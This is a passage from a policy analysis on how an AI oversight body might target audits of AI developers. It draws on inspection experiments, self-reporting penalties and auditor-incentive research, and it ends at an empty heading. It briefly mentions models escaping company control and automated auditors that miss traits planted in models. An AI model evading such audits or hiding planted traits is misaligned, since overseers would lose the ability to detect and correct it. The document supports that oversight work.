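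*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose officials normally decide which plants to visit. J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, describes the design in a summary with the same title. From a sample of 960 highly polluting plants, the researchers picked 481 at random for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each of the 481 got one guaranteed inspection early in the year and a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year. Officials could not direct these extra visits to the plants they suspected. The 481 plants got more than twice as many inspections as the others, but their compliance improved only slightly.

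The regulator's own choices were much more uneven. It visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and simulated the alternatives. Inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. A simulated result is less certain than a direct comparison, but the difference is large enough to make a pure lottery look wasteful. J-PAL points out that officials can also use discretion to pursue their own goals instead of the policy's. An official who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to find other developers more worrying.

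Random inspections can still do some good. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous Californian industries with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 18 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (8 to 51 per cent). They found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

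The US Department of Labor reviewed this study and rated its evidence as "moderate". The economists did not know all the firms in the regulator's lottery, so they chose comparison firms by matching on features such as industry and region. Some of those firms may have been in the draw but not inspected because an inspector decided to skip them.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three economists, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, studied a cleaner lottery in an inspection programme at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year OSHA ranked workplaces by the injury rates they had reported for two years earlier, then put about 3,500 of the worst on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones it would inspect.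 The economists could therefore compare about 7,000 cases in which the software had picked a workplace with 9,200 in which it had not. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted that a visit would prevent the most, and nearly as many by sending them where the model predicted the most injuries. In their appendix, they built a model with data from only the lists up to 2006, and it gave similar benefits on the lists from 2007 to 2010, so the gain did not depend on hindsight. OSHA's simple formula did worse because a workplace with a bad record is not necessarily dangerous today, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

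Firms can also avoid inspection by misreporting when their own reports determine who gets inspected. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that ranking by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply, while missing firms that report inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone badly. OSHA partly addressed this by adding to its list each year some workplaces that had ignored its survey or reported very low injury rates, in order to check their figures. An AI oversight body could do the same and treat an unusually clean record as a reason to check a developer.

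#### Why the draw has to be public

OSHA's programme offers a test of whether the threat of inspection alone changes behaviour. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors had not visited, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between those above and those below the cutoff, so the threat seems to have had no effect.

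But OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to the threat of inspection. The result is therefore weak evidence about an announced lottery, but it does confirm that a secret one does not deter. An oversight body should tell every unlisted developer that it is in the draw and what its chances of selection are.

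### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

The Californian result gives some support for auditing a few developers at random, because injuries fell even though nobody had picked those firms for looking dangerous. However, the budget example assumed that a light audit averts 15 per cent of a developer's preventable harm, while both workplace studies found an effect of only about 9 per cent. A fault in an AI developer's release process may also take weeks to find, whereas a workplace inspector can spot an unguarded saw in a minute.

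The statistical methods don't carry over to AI developers. Johnson and colleagues could learn which workplaces respond to inspection because they had about 16,000 cases and injuries are common enough to count. A body that oversees twelve developers might get one or two results a year from random audits, and it hopes to see no catastrophes at all. Suppose three of the nine unlisted developers have a serious fault that any light audit would find. Auditing three of the nine at random would still miss all the faulty ones 24 per cent of the time, so three clean results are only weak evidence that the ranking is right.

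Officials also have less reason than OSHA to rank by danger alone and skip the difficult guess about how much harm an audit would avert. OSHA found that it could do nearly as well by going where it expected the most injuries, but it can make a workplace admit an inspector, so the benefit of a visit probably varies less between workplaces than between AI developers. In the worked ranking, guesses of the share of harm that an audit could avert ranged from 5 per cent at Cedar to 30 per cent at Birch, and they changed the order completely.

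AI developers also change too quickly for a formula based on old records. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, records two years old, like OSHA's injury figures, would be six or seven releases out of date.

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. Officials overseeing AI have an advantage because there are only twelve developers, so an analyst can know each of them well. The evidence from Gujarat therefore supports using informed judgement to allocate most of the budget. A small part is worth spending on a lottery, the only method that sends auditors to developers nobody suspects.

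### How large a reserve to hold

Auditors' time cannot be saved up, so the body should fill most of its reserved time with work that auditors can postpone when something urgent happens.

The body with $5.4 million had planned three deep audits of leaders and two light audits of followers. It can create a reserve by rearranging that plan.

| Work | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep audits of two leaders | $3.0m | Any time |
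| Light audit of the third leader | $0.45m | First half of the year |
| Deepening that audit | $1.05m | Second half, unless a trigger takes its place |
| Light audit of a developer drawn by lot | $0.45m | Any time |
| Response to triggers | $0.45m | As needed; if unspent, a light audit of a follower |

For the draw, officials could give each of the four followers three tickets and each of the other five developers one. Each follower would then have an 18 per cent chance of an audit, and each of the others would have a 6 per cent chance. In a year without triggers, the whole plan averts about 143 units of harm, compared with 144 for the original. The difference is small because the reserve replaces the two least valuable audits in the original plan.

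An 18 per cent chance is too low to deter much. Under the earlier assumptions, where a developer gains 3 by cheating and loses 10 if auditors find out, a follower would still expect to gain by cheating. The body could deter more by auditing more developers at random, but each extra light audit would use $0.45 million that would avert more harm if spent on auditing a leader. The main purpose of the draw is to test the ranking. Someone outside the team that made the ranking should run the draw, so that nobody can steer the result.

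The $0.45 million for triggers would pay for one light audit or about seven first looks, if a first look takes two auditor-months at the earlier guess of $30,000 a month. If triggers arrive independently and average two a year, the body will face more than four in only about one year in twenty. But they may arrive together, since a new way to break safeguards could cause incidents at several developers in the same week. The body should therefore also agree in advance which other work it would interrupt.

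Postponing the third leader's deeper audit frees a further $1.05 million. Deepening an audit averts 30 per cent of any developer's preventable harm, so the body should move that money only if the other developer now seems to have more preventable harm than the leader's 100 units. It should also keep secret which leader is third. If triggers displace the deeper audit in one year in five, each leader still has a 93 per cent chance of a deep audit, which is enough to deter the leader under the earlier assumptions.

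The shortage of AI specialists need not prevent random audits. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and logs, and audits of how the company makes decisions. They judge that findings about models go out of date fastest and require the scarcest skills, while ordinary security and governance auditors can do much of the other work. A random audit that concentrates on systems and decisions would therefore leave most of the AI specialists free to audit the leading developers.

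### What counts as a trigger

Officials should write down in advance what will trigger an investigation. Otherwise they will tend to investigate whatever is in the news, and a developer with a good press office may escape attention.

| Trigger | What should start a check | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | A model injures someone, attacks outsiders or escapes the company's control, or a thief copies the weights | Ask the company to preserve its logs, then read them |
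| Whistleblower report | Someone with inside knowledge makes a specific claim that auditors can check | Interview the person and request the records they describe |
| Capability jump | A new model gains more on private tests than the developer's models gained in the whole previous year | Repeat the tests and ask what changed in training |
| Refusal of access | The developer rejects a reasonable request or leaves it unanswered for a month | Count the missing information against it and test its public model |

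A trigger should first lead to a brief check, because many triggers will turn out to be harmless. An employee who reports a problem may be angry about something else, and a competitor may send a false tip to waste a rival's time. A capability jump may come from test questions that leaked into the training data. Two auditors can usually learn within a month whether there is enough evidence to justify a light audit.

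Refusal is the hardest trigger to act on if the body has no legal right of entry, because the developer can refuse again. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest for uses such as health and defence. Where a government has done this, a developer that turns auditors away gives up public contracts, but this doesn't help with a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

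### How a developer joins or leaves the list

Officials should rescore all twelve developers every three months to keep pace with new models. An unlisted developer should join the list if it ranks above the lowest-ranked listed developer in two consecutive reviews. Requiring two reviews prevents pairs like Alder and Damson, whose order depended on small changes in the scoring weights, from swapping places every quarter. An unlisted developer should join the list immediately if a triggered or random audit finds a serious fault.

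A developer should leave the deep-audit list only when auditors have confirmed that it fixed the faults they found and it has ranked below the cutoff at two reviews. It then goes back into the draw. OSHA, by contrast, generally exempted a workplace for at least two years after a full inspection, which was a sensible way to avoid repeat visits when thousands of workplaces were waiting. An AI developer could replace its best model several times in two years, so an exemption that long would bring back the problem of the fixed list.

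The body should announce when a developer enters the draw for random audits, since a company can respond to a possible audit only if it knows one could happen. It should not announce which developers are drawn. Auditors should begin a random audit by asking for existing test results and access logs, before the company has time to tidy them up.

### Reading what developers publish

Between audits, an analyst can learn a lot from public documents. Software can compare each new version of a developer's safety framework with the previous one and show every promise the company has removed or weakened. This takes minutes and is one of the few checks officials can do for all twelve developers every week.

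Reviewing published frameworks can't show whether a company keeps the promises that remain in them. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some developers publish no framework, and the Illinois Act will not require the smaller ones to publish one.

Ratings such as the AI Safety Index save officials some reading, because outside experts have already compared the companies. But a company can raise its grade by publishing more, without changing how it trains or guards its models. The ratings also come out too rarely to give early warning. By December, most of the evidence behind the 2026 grades was six months old. A large change in a company's position, like xAI's fall this year, is a better reason for a first look than a low grade that has not changed.

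Incident reports cover harm that has already happened, and the legal duty to report has gaps, such as the one in Illinois for stolen weights. A developer may also report no incidents because it monitors its models badly and doesn't notice them. If two companies have similar numbers of users and one reports thirty incidents while the other reports none, the second may be the better one to visit.

Officials could also ask for the work of a company's internal auditors, who are employees or contractors reporting to its board. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers who sign the EU code must decide who assesses their risk management and report the results to the board or a similar body. Internal auditors can see far more than outsiders can, but they depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues recognise that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving firm still run by its founders.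 Internal auditors' reports are most useful when they contain bad news, because a company has little reason to invent it.

### Reducing penalties for companies that report themselves

An oversight body can learn about some faults by penalizing developers less for faults they report than for faults they keep quiet about. Many laws already work this way. For example, a driver who causes an accident and leaves the scene usually faces a heavier penalty than one who stays and reports it.

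*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount for self-reporting should be. If the penalty for those caught is s and the chance of an examination is p, someone who stays silent faces an expected penalty of p × s. An offender will report the offence if the penalty for doing so, r, is no higher than p × s. When the authority sets r equal to p × s, the expected penalty is the same as it was without self-reporting, so just as many people break the rule. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess.

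Suppose nine developers each face a 30 per cent chance of an audit and would lose 10 if it exposed cheating. The body can set the penalty for confessing at 3, which is a cheater's expected loss from staying silent. Without confessions, the body needs an average of 2.7 audits a year to maintain the 30 per cent chance. If three developers have cheated and confess, it draws only from the other six and needs an average of 1.8 audits, which frees a third of the auditors' time.

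The saving depends on keeping up the audits. With the reserve described above, a follower has an 18 per cent chance of being audited, so it will confess only if the penalty is 1.8 or less. Cheating gains it 3, so it could cheat, confess and still be at least 1.2 better off. The body would learn what happened and could correct its ranking, but it would not have stopped the cheating. If the chance of an audit fell to zero, followers would confess only if there were no penalty.

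Kaplow and Shavell also prove that, in their model, some examination is always worth its cost once offenders can report themselves. Otherwise, examinations may cost so much that it is best to do none. Self-reporting makes the first few almost free. When the chance of examination is tiny, the penalty for confessing is tiny too, so nearly everyone breaks the rule and reports it, leaving hardly anybody to examine.

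Real developers would confess less readily than those in the model, who have only the fine to lose. A company that admits to skipping a safety test may also lose customers, and a discount on a $1 million fine would not make up for that. Officials could offer to keep a first report confidential for a few months while the company fixes the fault. Companies also can't report faults they don't know about, and those may be the most dangerous.

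If every reported incident triggered a full audit, developers would have a good reason not to report. The body should check only the incident when the developer reports it promptly, and start a light audit when it learns of the incident in another way. This gives up some information about developers that report their own incidents, but Kaplow and Shavell's argument depends on treating them more leniently than those that stay silent.

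### Testing models without the developer's help

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because the developer can't see the auditors' questions or give them a safer version. An oversight body should run a standard set of tests on every capable open-weight model within days of its release, then keep the results to compare with the next model's.

Auditors can test models that run on the developer's own servers by opening accounts as ordinary customers. The developer may close an account if the auditor's questions look like an attempt at misuse. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to create safe harbours to protect people who test models in good faith. Even with that protection, auditors can't use customer accounts to test models that only the developer's staff use.

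Automated tools make it possible to repeat such tests every month. Petri can run the same scenarios on every developer's public models, and the automated auditor that Sheshadri and colleagues built can question a model without human help. Even with its best tool, that auditor often missed the trait planted in the model, so officials should not treat a clean result as reassurance. The tools are better at detecting changes between tests.

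Frequent testing also creates false alarms. Testing nine developers monthly means 108 tests a year. If one test in ten gives a false alarm, the body will get about eleven, more than its reserve can investigate. It would have to tighten the threshold until only about one test in a hundred gives a false alarm, and would then miss more real problems.

#### Can a model judge a safety argument?

Automation would save much more time if a model could also read developers' safety arguments and decide which were weak. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal much higher than the other, then asked models to pick the better proposal.

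Other experienced researchers agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, though the gap between the best model and the researchers is clearer.

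The models' mistakes are relevant to automating the comparison of safety frameworks. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On 18 pairs written for the same question, they did 17 percentage points better when the question was hidden. A model with the same bias might rate a safety framework that addresses every heading in the regulations above one that would protect people better.

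*TASTE* measures judgement of research plans, which is only loosely related to judging whether a company's safeguards work. It may also underestimate both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the best model used few tokens and could not search the web. That model did do better with more thinking, as it scored only 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting.

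For now, officials can use models to find changed promises, missing sections and contradictions between documents, all of which a person can check quickly. They should not let a model decide which developer has the stronger safety case. If they ask for a comparison anyway, they should run it twice, swapping the order of the two safety cases, and ignore the answer if it changes.

Human judgement needs similar care. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in the study agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve this. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only for judgements in which a researcher was still highly confident after talking to a colleague about them. Officials who disagree about whether a signal justifies an audit could also discuss the cases, then act first on those where they remain confident.

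### From a cheap signal to a deep audit

Elm is a hypothetical follower that sells a coding agent and keeps its weights private. Officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a serious hidden fault. Its preventable harm is 210 units if it does and 10 units if it doesn't, so its expected preventable harm is 30 units, and it is not on the list for a deep audit.

In April, Elm's new model solves 26 of 40 private hacking tasks in an automated test, up from 11 for the previous model. The difference is too large to be luck, and two auditors get almost the same result when they repeat the test from ordinary customer accounts. In its published framework, Elm promises a new risk assessment after any substantial gain in capability, but it has not published one. When officials ask for it, Elm replies that the gain was not substantial.

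The officials estimate that a developer with a serious fault has a 60 per cent chance of producing signs like these within a year, and a developer without one has a 10 per cent chance. The signs are therefore six times as likely if Elm has a fault. They raise the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 per cent, and the expected preventable harm to 90 units. That is three times the figure for a typical follower but below the 100 units for the third leader. The body draws on its reserve for a light audit of Elm and leaves the third leader's deeper audit in place.

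During the light audit, two employees separately say that Elm did assess the new model and that its head of security asked for a delay. Managers released it anyway and told staff to keep the assessment as a draft. Officials judge that auditors would be six times as likely to hear such an account at a company with a serious fault as at one without. The odds that Elm has a serious fault are now 36 to 9, a probability of 80 per cent, and the expected harm is 170 units. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is only roughly true because a fast-improving model puts pressure on any company's release process. Even at a probability of 50 per cent, Elm would have 110 units of preventable harm, slightly more than the leader.

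The body postpones the leader's deeper audit and moves the $1.05 million to Elm, where it should avert about 51 units of harm instead of 30. The auditors can now read the draft assessment, work out who approved the release and check the logs for other models the company released the same way. Elm joins the list, and the leader has first claim on next year's money. If the employees had produced a careful assessment and a good reason for not publishing it, the officials might have lowered the probability back to 10 per cent and returned Elm to the draw.

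## Detecting when coverage has outrun audit quality

An oversight body can easily count how many developers have had an audit, but the count stays the same when the audits get worse. In the budget example, light audits of all twelve developers averted 66.75 units of harm because each audit averted 15 per cent of its developer's preventable harm. If hurried auditors averted only 5 per cent, the total would fall to about 22 units, but the official statistics would still show full coverage.

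Audit quality tends to fall when a law requires more audits than competent auditors can do. An auditor with too many clients narrows the scope of each audit and reuses text from the last one. Less competent firms enter the market, and a company that chooses its own auditor can pick one that is unlikely to object. If companies may not proceed without a proper audit, they instead wait for an auditor and miss the deadline. Three recent mandates had some of these problems, though a shortage of auditors was clearly the main cause in only one.

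### A queue for medical device certificates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation required the makers of many existing devices to get new certificates by 26 May 2024. Government-approved private organisations called notified bodies do the checking. According to Casus Consulting, about 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by the deadline, but a survey in October 2022 found that manufacturers had filed only about 8,000 applications and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 new certificates. Even if the notified bodies had issued all 2,000 since the regulation took effect in May 2021, replacing the rest one for one at that rate would have taken about fifteen years.

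Team-NB (2023), the notified bodies' association, wrote that recertifying every device in time had evidently become impossible by the end of 2021. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that by May 2024 certifying capacity had risen significantly and yearly figures for applications had grown from 1,661 in 2020 to 14,539 in 2023, but some manufacturers had still not moved their products to the new rules. A later deadline gives auditors time to hire but also gives companies a reason to wait, which the EU limited by offering the extra time only for devices whose makers applied by the original date.

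This shortage was easy to see because a manufacturer can't sell a device without a certificate. AI developers can mostly release models without an auditor's approval, so a shortage of AI auditors would be more likely to produce poor reports than a queue. The 39 notified bodies also had thousands of products to assess, while an AI regulator might need audits of a dozen companies.

### New York's audits of hiring software

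Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to get an independent audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and race. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American employers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

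For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job seekers. An employer with no posted audit might be ignoring the law, but it might also use no such software, or have decided that its software doesn't influence hiring enough to be covered, which the law largely leaves to employers to judge. Illinois could have the same difficulty, because its list of large developers will come from the developers' own filings.

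The audits that employers did post were often uninformative. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Most of the reports used real hiring data, but 16 per cent used test data, and in at least one case the auditor used a random number generator to make up candidates' scores. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The law lets employers pool their data, so this may have been legal, but a job seeker could not tell how much of an audit described the employer that posted it.

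Missing data could also have hidden discrimination. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of them could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

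The city's own checks caught little of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of how the city enforced the law. City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law.

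The department blamed limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including all those with duplicated results.

The audits were weak mainly because the law required so little, employers decided whether it applied to them, and officials rarely checked. A shortage of auditors explains little of this, since the required calculation is simple and eleven audit firms were offering it. Most of these employers rent software from a vendor and cannot give an auditor the vendor's training data, whereas an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence its auditor needs. But an AI regulator could easily repeat the city's mistake of accepting reports without reading them closely.

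### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer match. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside auditor every year to check how they handle illegal content, risks to children and other dangers. Only about two dozen services had published audits by the second round, their algorithms change constantly, and each company chooses and pays its auditor. The regime will soon also apply to a leading AI developer. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and compliance is due by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

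Three of the biggest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). These firms had plenty of staff, but they avoided the hardest judgements. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating them. EY had also agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means, so where the Act is vague, it relied on Meta's own definitions, if there were any. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

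Auditors also tested the same duty in different ways. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-round reports. Under the Act, users must be able to change how a platform recommends content to them. YouTube's auditors compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that the option existed and was easy to find, and wrote nearly identical reports on the two services. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to decide whether its settings had worked throughout the year.

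Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they admitted the limits of their assessment, while YouTube's auditors reached positive ones for claims they did not support with figures. The researchers could read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they described. But if readers treat an auditor's admission of uncertainty as a failure by the company, companies will prefer auditors who sound certain.

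X changed to a more lenient auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. Albert recounts that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the next round. BDO follows the same industry guidance as the big accounting firms, and it gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating X. Of the nineteen companies, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI has since rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for a second year in a row. But Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits the site, so even a critical auditor may not change what a company does.

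KPMG (2026), which does some of these audits itself, describes the second round as a steady improvement. Positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The platforms may have complied better, or their auditors may have become easier to satisfy. An overseer needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Paying auditors for the faults they find

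*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show how paying auditors more when they catch a company breaking the rules can fail to make them try harder. In the model, each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. The AI company sees this choice and then decides whether to take safety precautions. Good auditors often catch an unsafe company and poor ones never do, but a good audit costs the auditor one unit more. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart.

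Suppose the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, earns no bounty for deterring them, and loses the 1 unit it spent on audit quality. Auditors learn to stop investing in quality, and companies then go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor a fee and taking it back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a fee of 1.2, the payments in the simplest case are as follows.

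| Auditor's choice | Company's response | Auditor's gain with a bounty | Auditor's gain with a fee it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good audits | Behaves safely | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor audits | Cuts corners | 0 | 0 |

The fee makes good audits worthwhile as long as it exceeds their extra cost. In simulations where auditors and companies copied their more successful peers, this kind of fee greatly increased the number of good auditors, though some later became complacent. Adding a bounty made the fee less effective. The benefits were also weaker with 10 AI companies than with 50, and the real market is closer to 10. Where the risks are low, paying for good audits can slow companies down for little benefit.

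The government has to find out when an auditor has missed something, or a poor auditor will keep the fee. If it discovers only some of the misses, the fee multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed the extra cost of a good audit. Suppose a thorough audit costs $300,000 more than a superficial one and the government discovers 30 per cent of missed faults. The auditor must then stand to lose more than $1 million, whether from the fee or from another penalty such as losing its licence. If the government waited for disasters to reveal bad audits, it would discover far too few, so it needs to re-check some audits itself.

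### An experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a similar combination of payments and re-checks. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the main limit on particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

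The researchers changed how audits worked at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the most polluting plants made most of the reductions. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were more honest in the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

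The experiment is good evidence that auditors become more honest when their clients no longer choose and pay them and somebody checks their work. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Pollution is also much easier to re-measure than the quality of an AI company's decisions. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later, whereas a developer may have replaced the model by then. AI auditors would need to keep the model version, test questions and records behind each finding so that others could repeat the work.

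### Too few clients for independence

An auditor with clients of equal size needs at least seven clients to stay below the 15 per cent fee share that accounting uses as a warning of dependence, and at least ten to stay within the stricter 10 per cent limit. There are only about five to twelve large developers worldwide. If two specialist firms shared twelve of them equally, each client would provide nearly 17 per cent of its auditor's fees. One firm with all twelve would get about 8 per cent from each, but nobody else would have the experience to check its work.

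A specialist can stay below the limit by finding other income. If a deep audit costs $1 million, the auditor needs total revenue of at least $6.7 million to stay within 15 per cent, or $10 million to stay within 10 per cent. Large accounting firms easily stay below the limit, but the platform audits suggest that this isn't enough. Meta's audit fee is tiny compared with EY's revenue, yet EY still agreed not to interpret the law. A partner may depend on one client even if the firm does not, and the firm may hope to sell that client other services. Overseers should therefore ask how much of the lead auditor's work comes from the developer, and include consulting fees when they calculate the developer's share of the firm's revenue.

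### Pooled payment, rotation and second auditors

The remedy with the best evidence is for developers to pay into a common fund and let the overseer assign the auditors. If twelve developers each paid $1 million, the fund could buy twelve of the cheapest deep audits. Choosing entirely at random, as in Gujarat, would work badly when only one or two teams can test for biological weapons, so the overseer should draw from the qualified teams. A developer should be able to reject an auditor because it also works for a competitor, but not because it is known to be strict. Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore alternative payment models, along with standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Such a fund would normally need a new law, because statutes like the one in Illinois, whose audits start in 2028, let the developer choose the auditor.

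Rotation means making companies change auditors every few years, as some other EU audit rules do. It limits how close a company and its auditor can become, but it uses more of the auditors' scarce time. If, as before, a repeat audit takes half as long as a first one, five years with one auditor would take as much time as three first audits, while a different auditor each year would take as much as five. A fixed term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise. The developer should need the overseer's consent to end the term early, or it could use rotation to remove an auditor who criticizes it.

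The best remedy to start with is to have a second auditor repeat part of the first one's work. Re-checking one audit in five, at half the effort of the original, adds 10 per cent to the total work. This discourages careless work in every audit if nobody knows in advance which ones the overseer will re-check, and it makes Bova and colleagues' refundable fee possible. The overseer doesn't have to choose the first auditor but does need access to the full evidence.

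### What an overseer can measure

Overseers can track several signs of quality without redoing every audit.

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between auditors | Give two teams the same evidence and compare their findings | The teams disagree on serious faults |
| Repeat audits | Have a second team redo part of a random sample | The second team finds faults that the first one missed |
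| Access obtained | List every request and whether the developer granted it | Refusals rise but conclusions stay positive |
| Hours by specialism | Collect time records for each part of the audit | Specialists spend too little time to have done the tests |
| Faults found later | Compare each incident with the previous audit | The auditor had evidence of the fault and missed it |
| Reused text | Compare reports with ordinary software | Different systems get the same conclusions |

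Auditors can often agree by chance when nearly every opinion is positive. In the second round of platform audits, 79 per cent of opinions were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments and 6 per cent were negative. Two auditors who gave opinions at random in those proportions would agree 65 per cent of the time. Comparing the faults auditors find is more useful than comparing their overall opinions. In New York, city officials and the Comptroller's staff read the same 32 companies' audits. The officials found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

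An overseer can also test auditors by giving them an invented developer's records with, say, ten hidden faults, such as a former employee who can still access the weights or a bad test result left out of the final report. A team that finds only three of them is not ready to lead an audit. With only five or ten audits a year, this test would provide results sooner than waiting for incidents.

The number of faults found after audits may rise because auditors have become worse or because the overseer has started looking harder. The overseer should therefore calculate the share of re-checked audits that missed a serious fault, and re-check in the same way each year. It should also confirm that the fault existed at the time of the audit, because an audit in March could not have caught a safeguard that the developer weakened in June.

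Access and time records are easier to interpret. Suppose auditors asked for twenty sets of records last year and received eighteen, but received only nine this year. If they reach the same favourable conclusion with the same confidence, something is probably wrong. Likewise, if auditors report that they tested protections against hackers, they should have logged a plausible number of hours from people who know how to break into computers.

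### Inspecting the auditors

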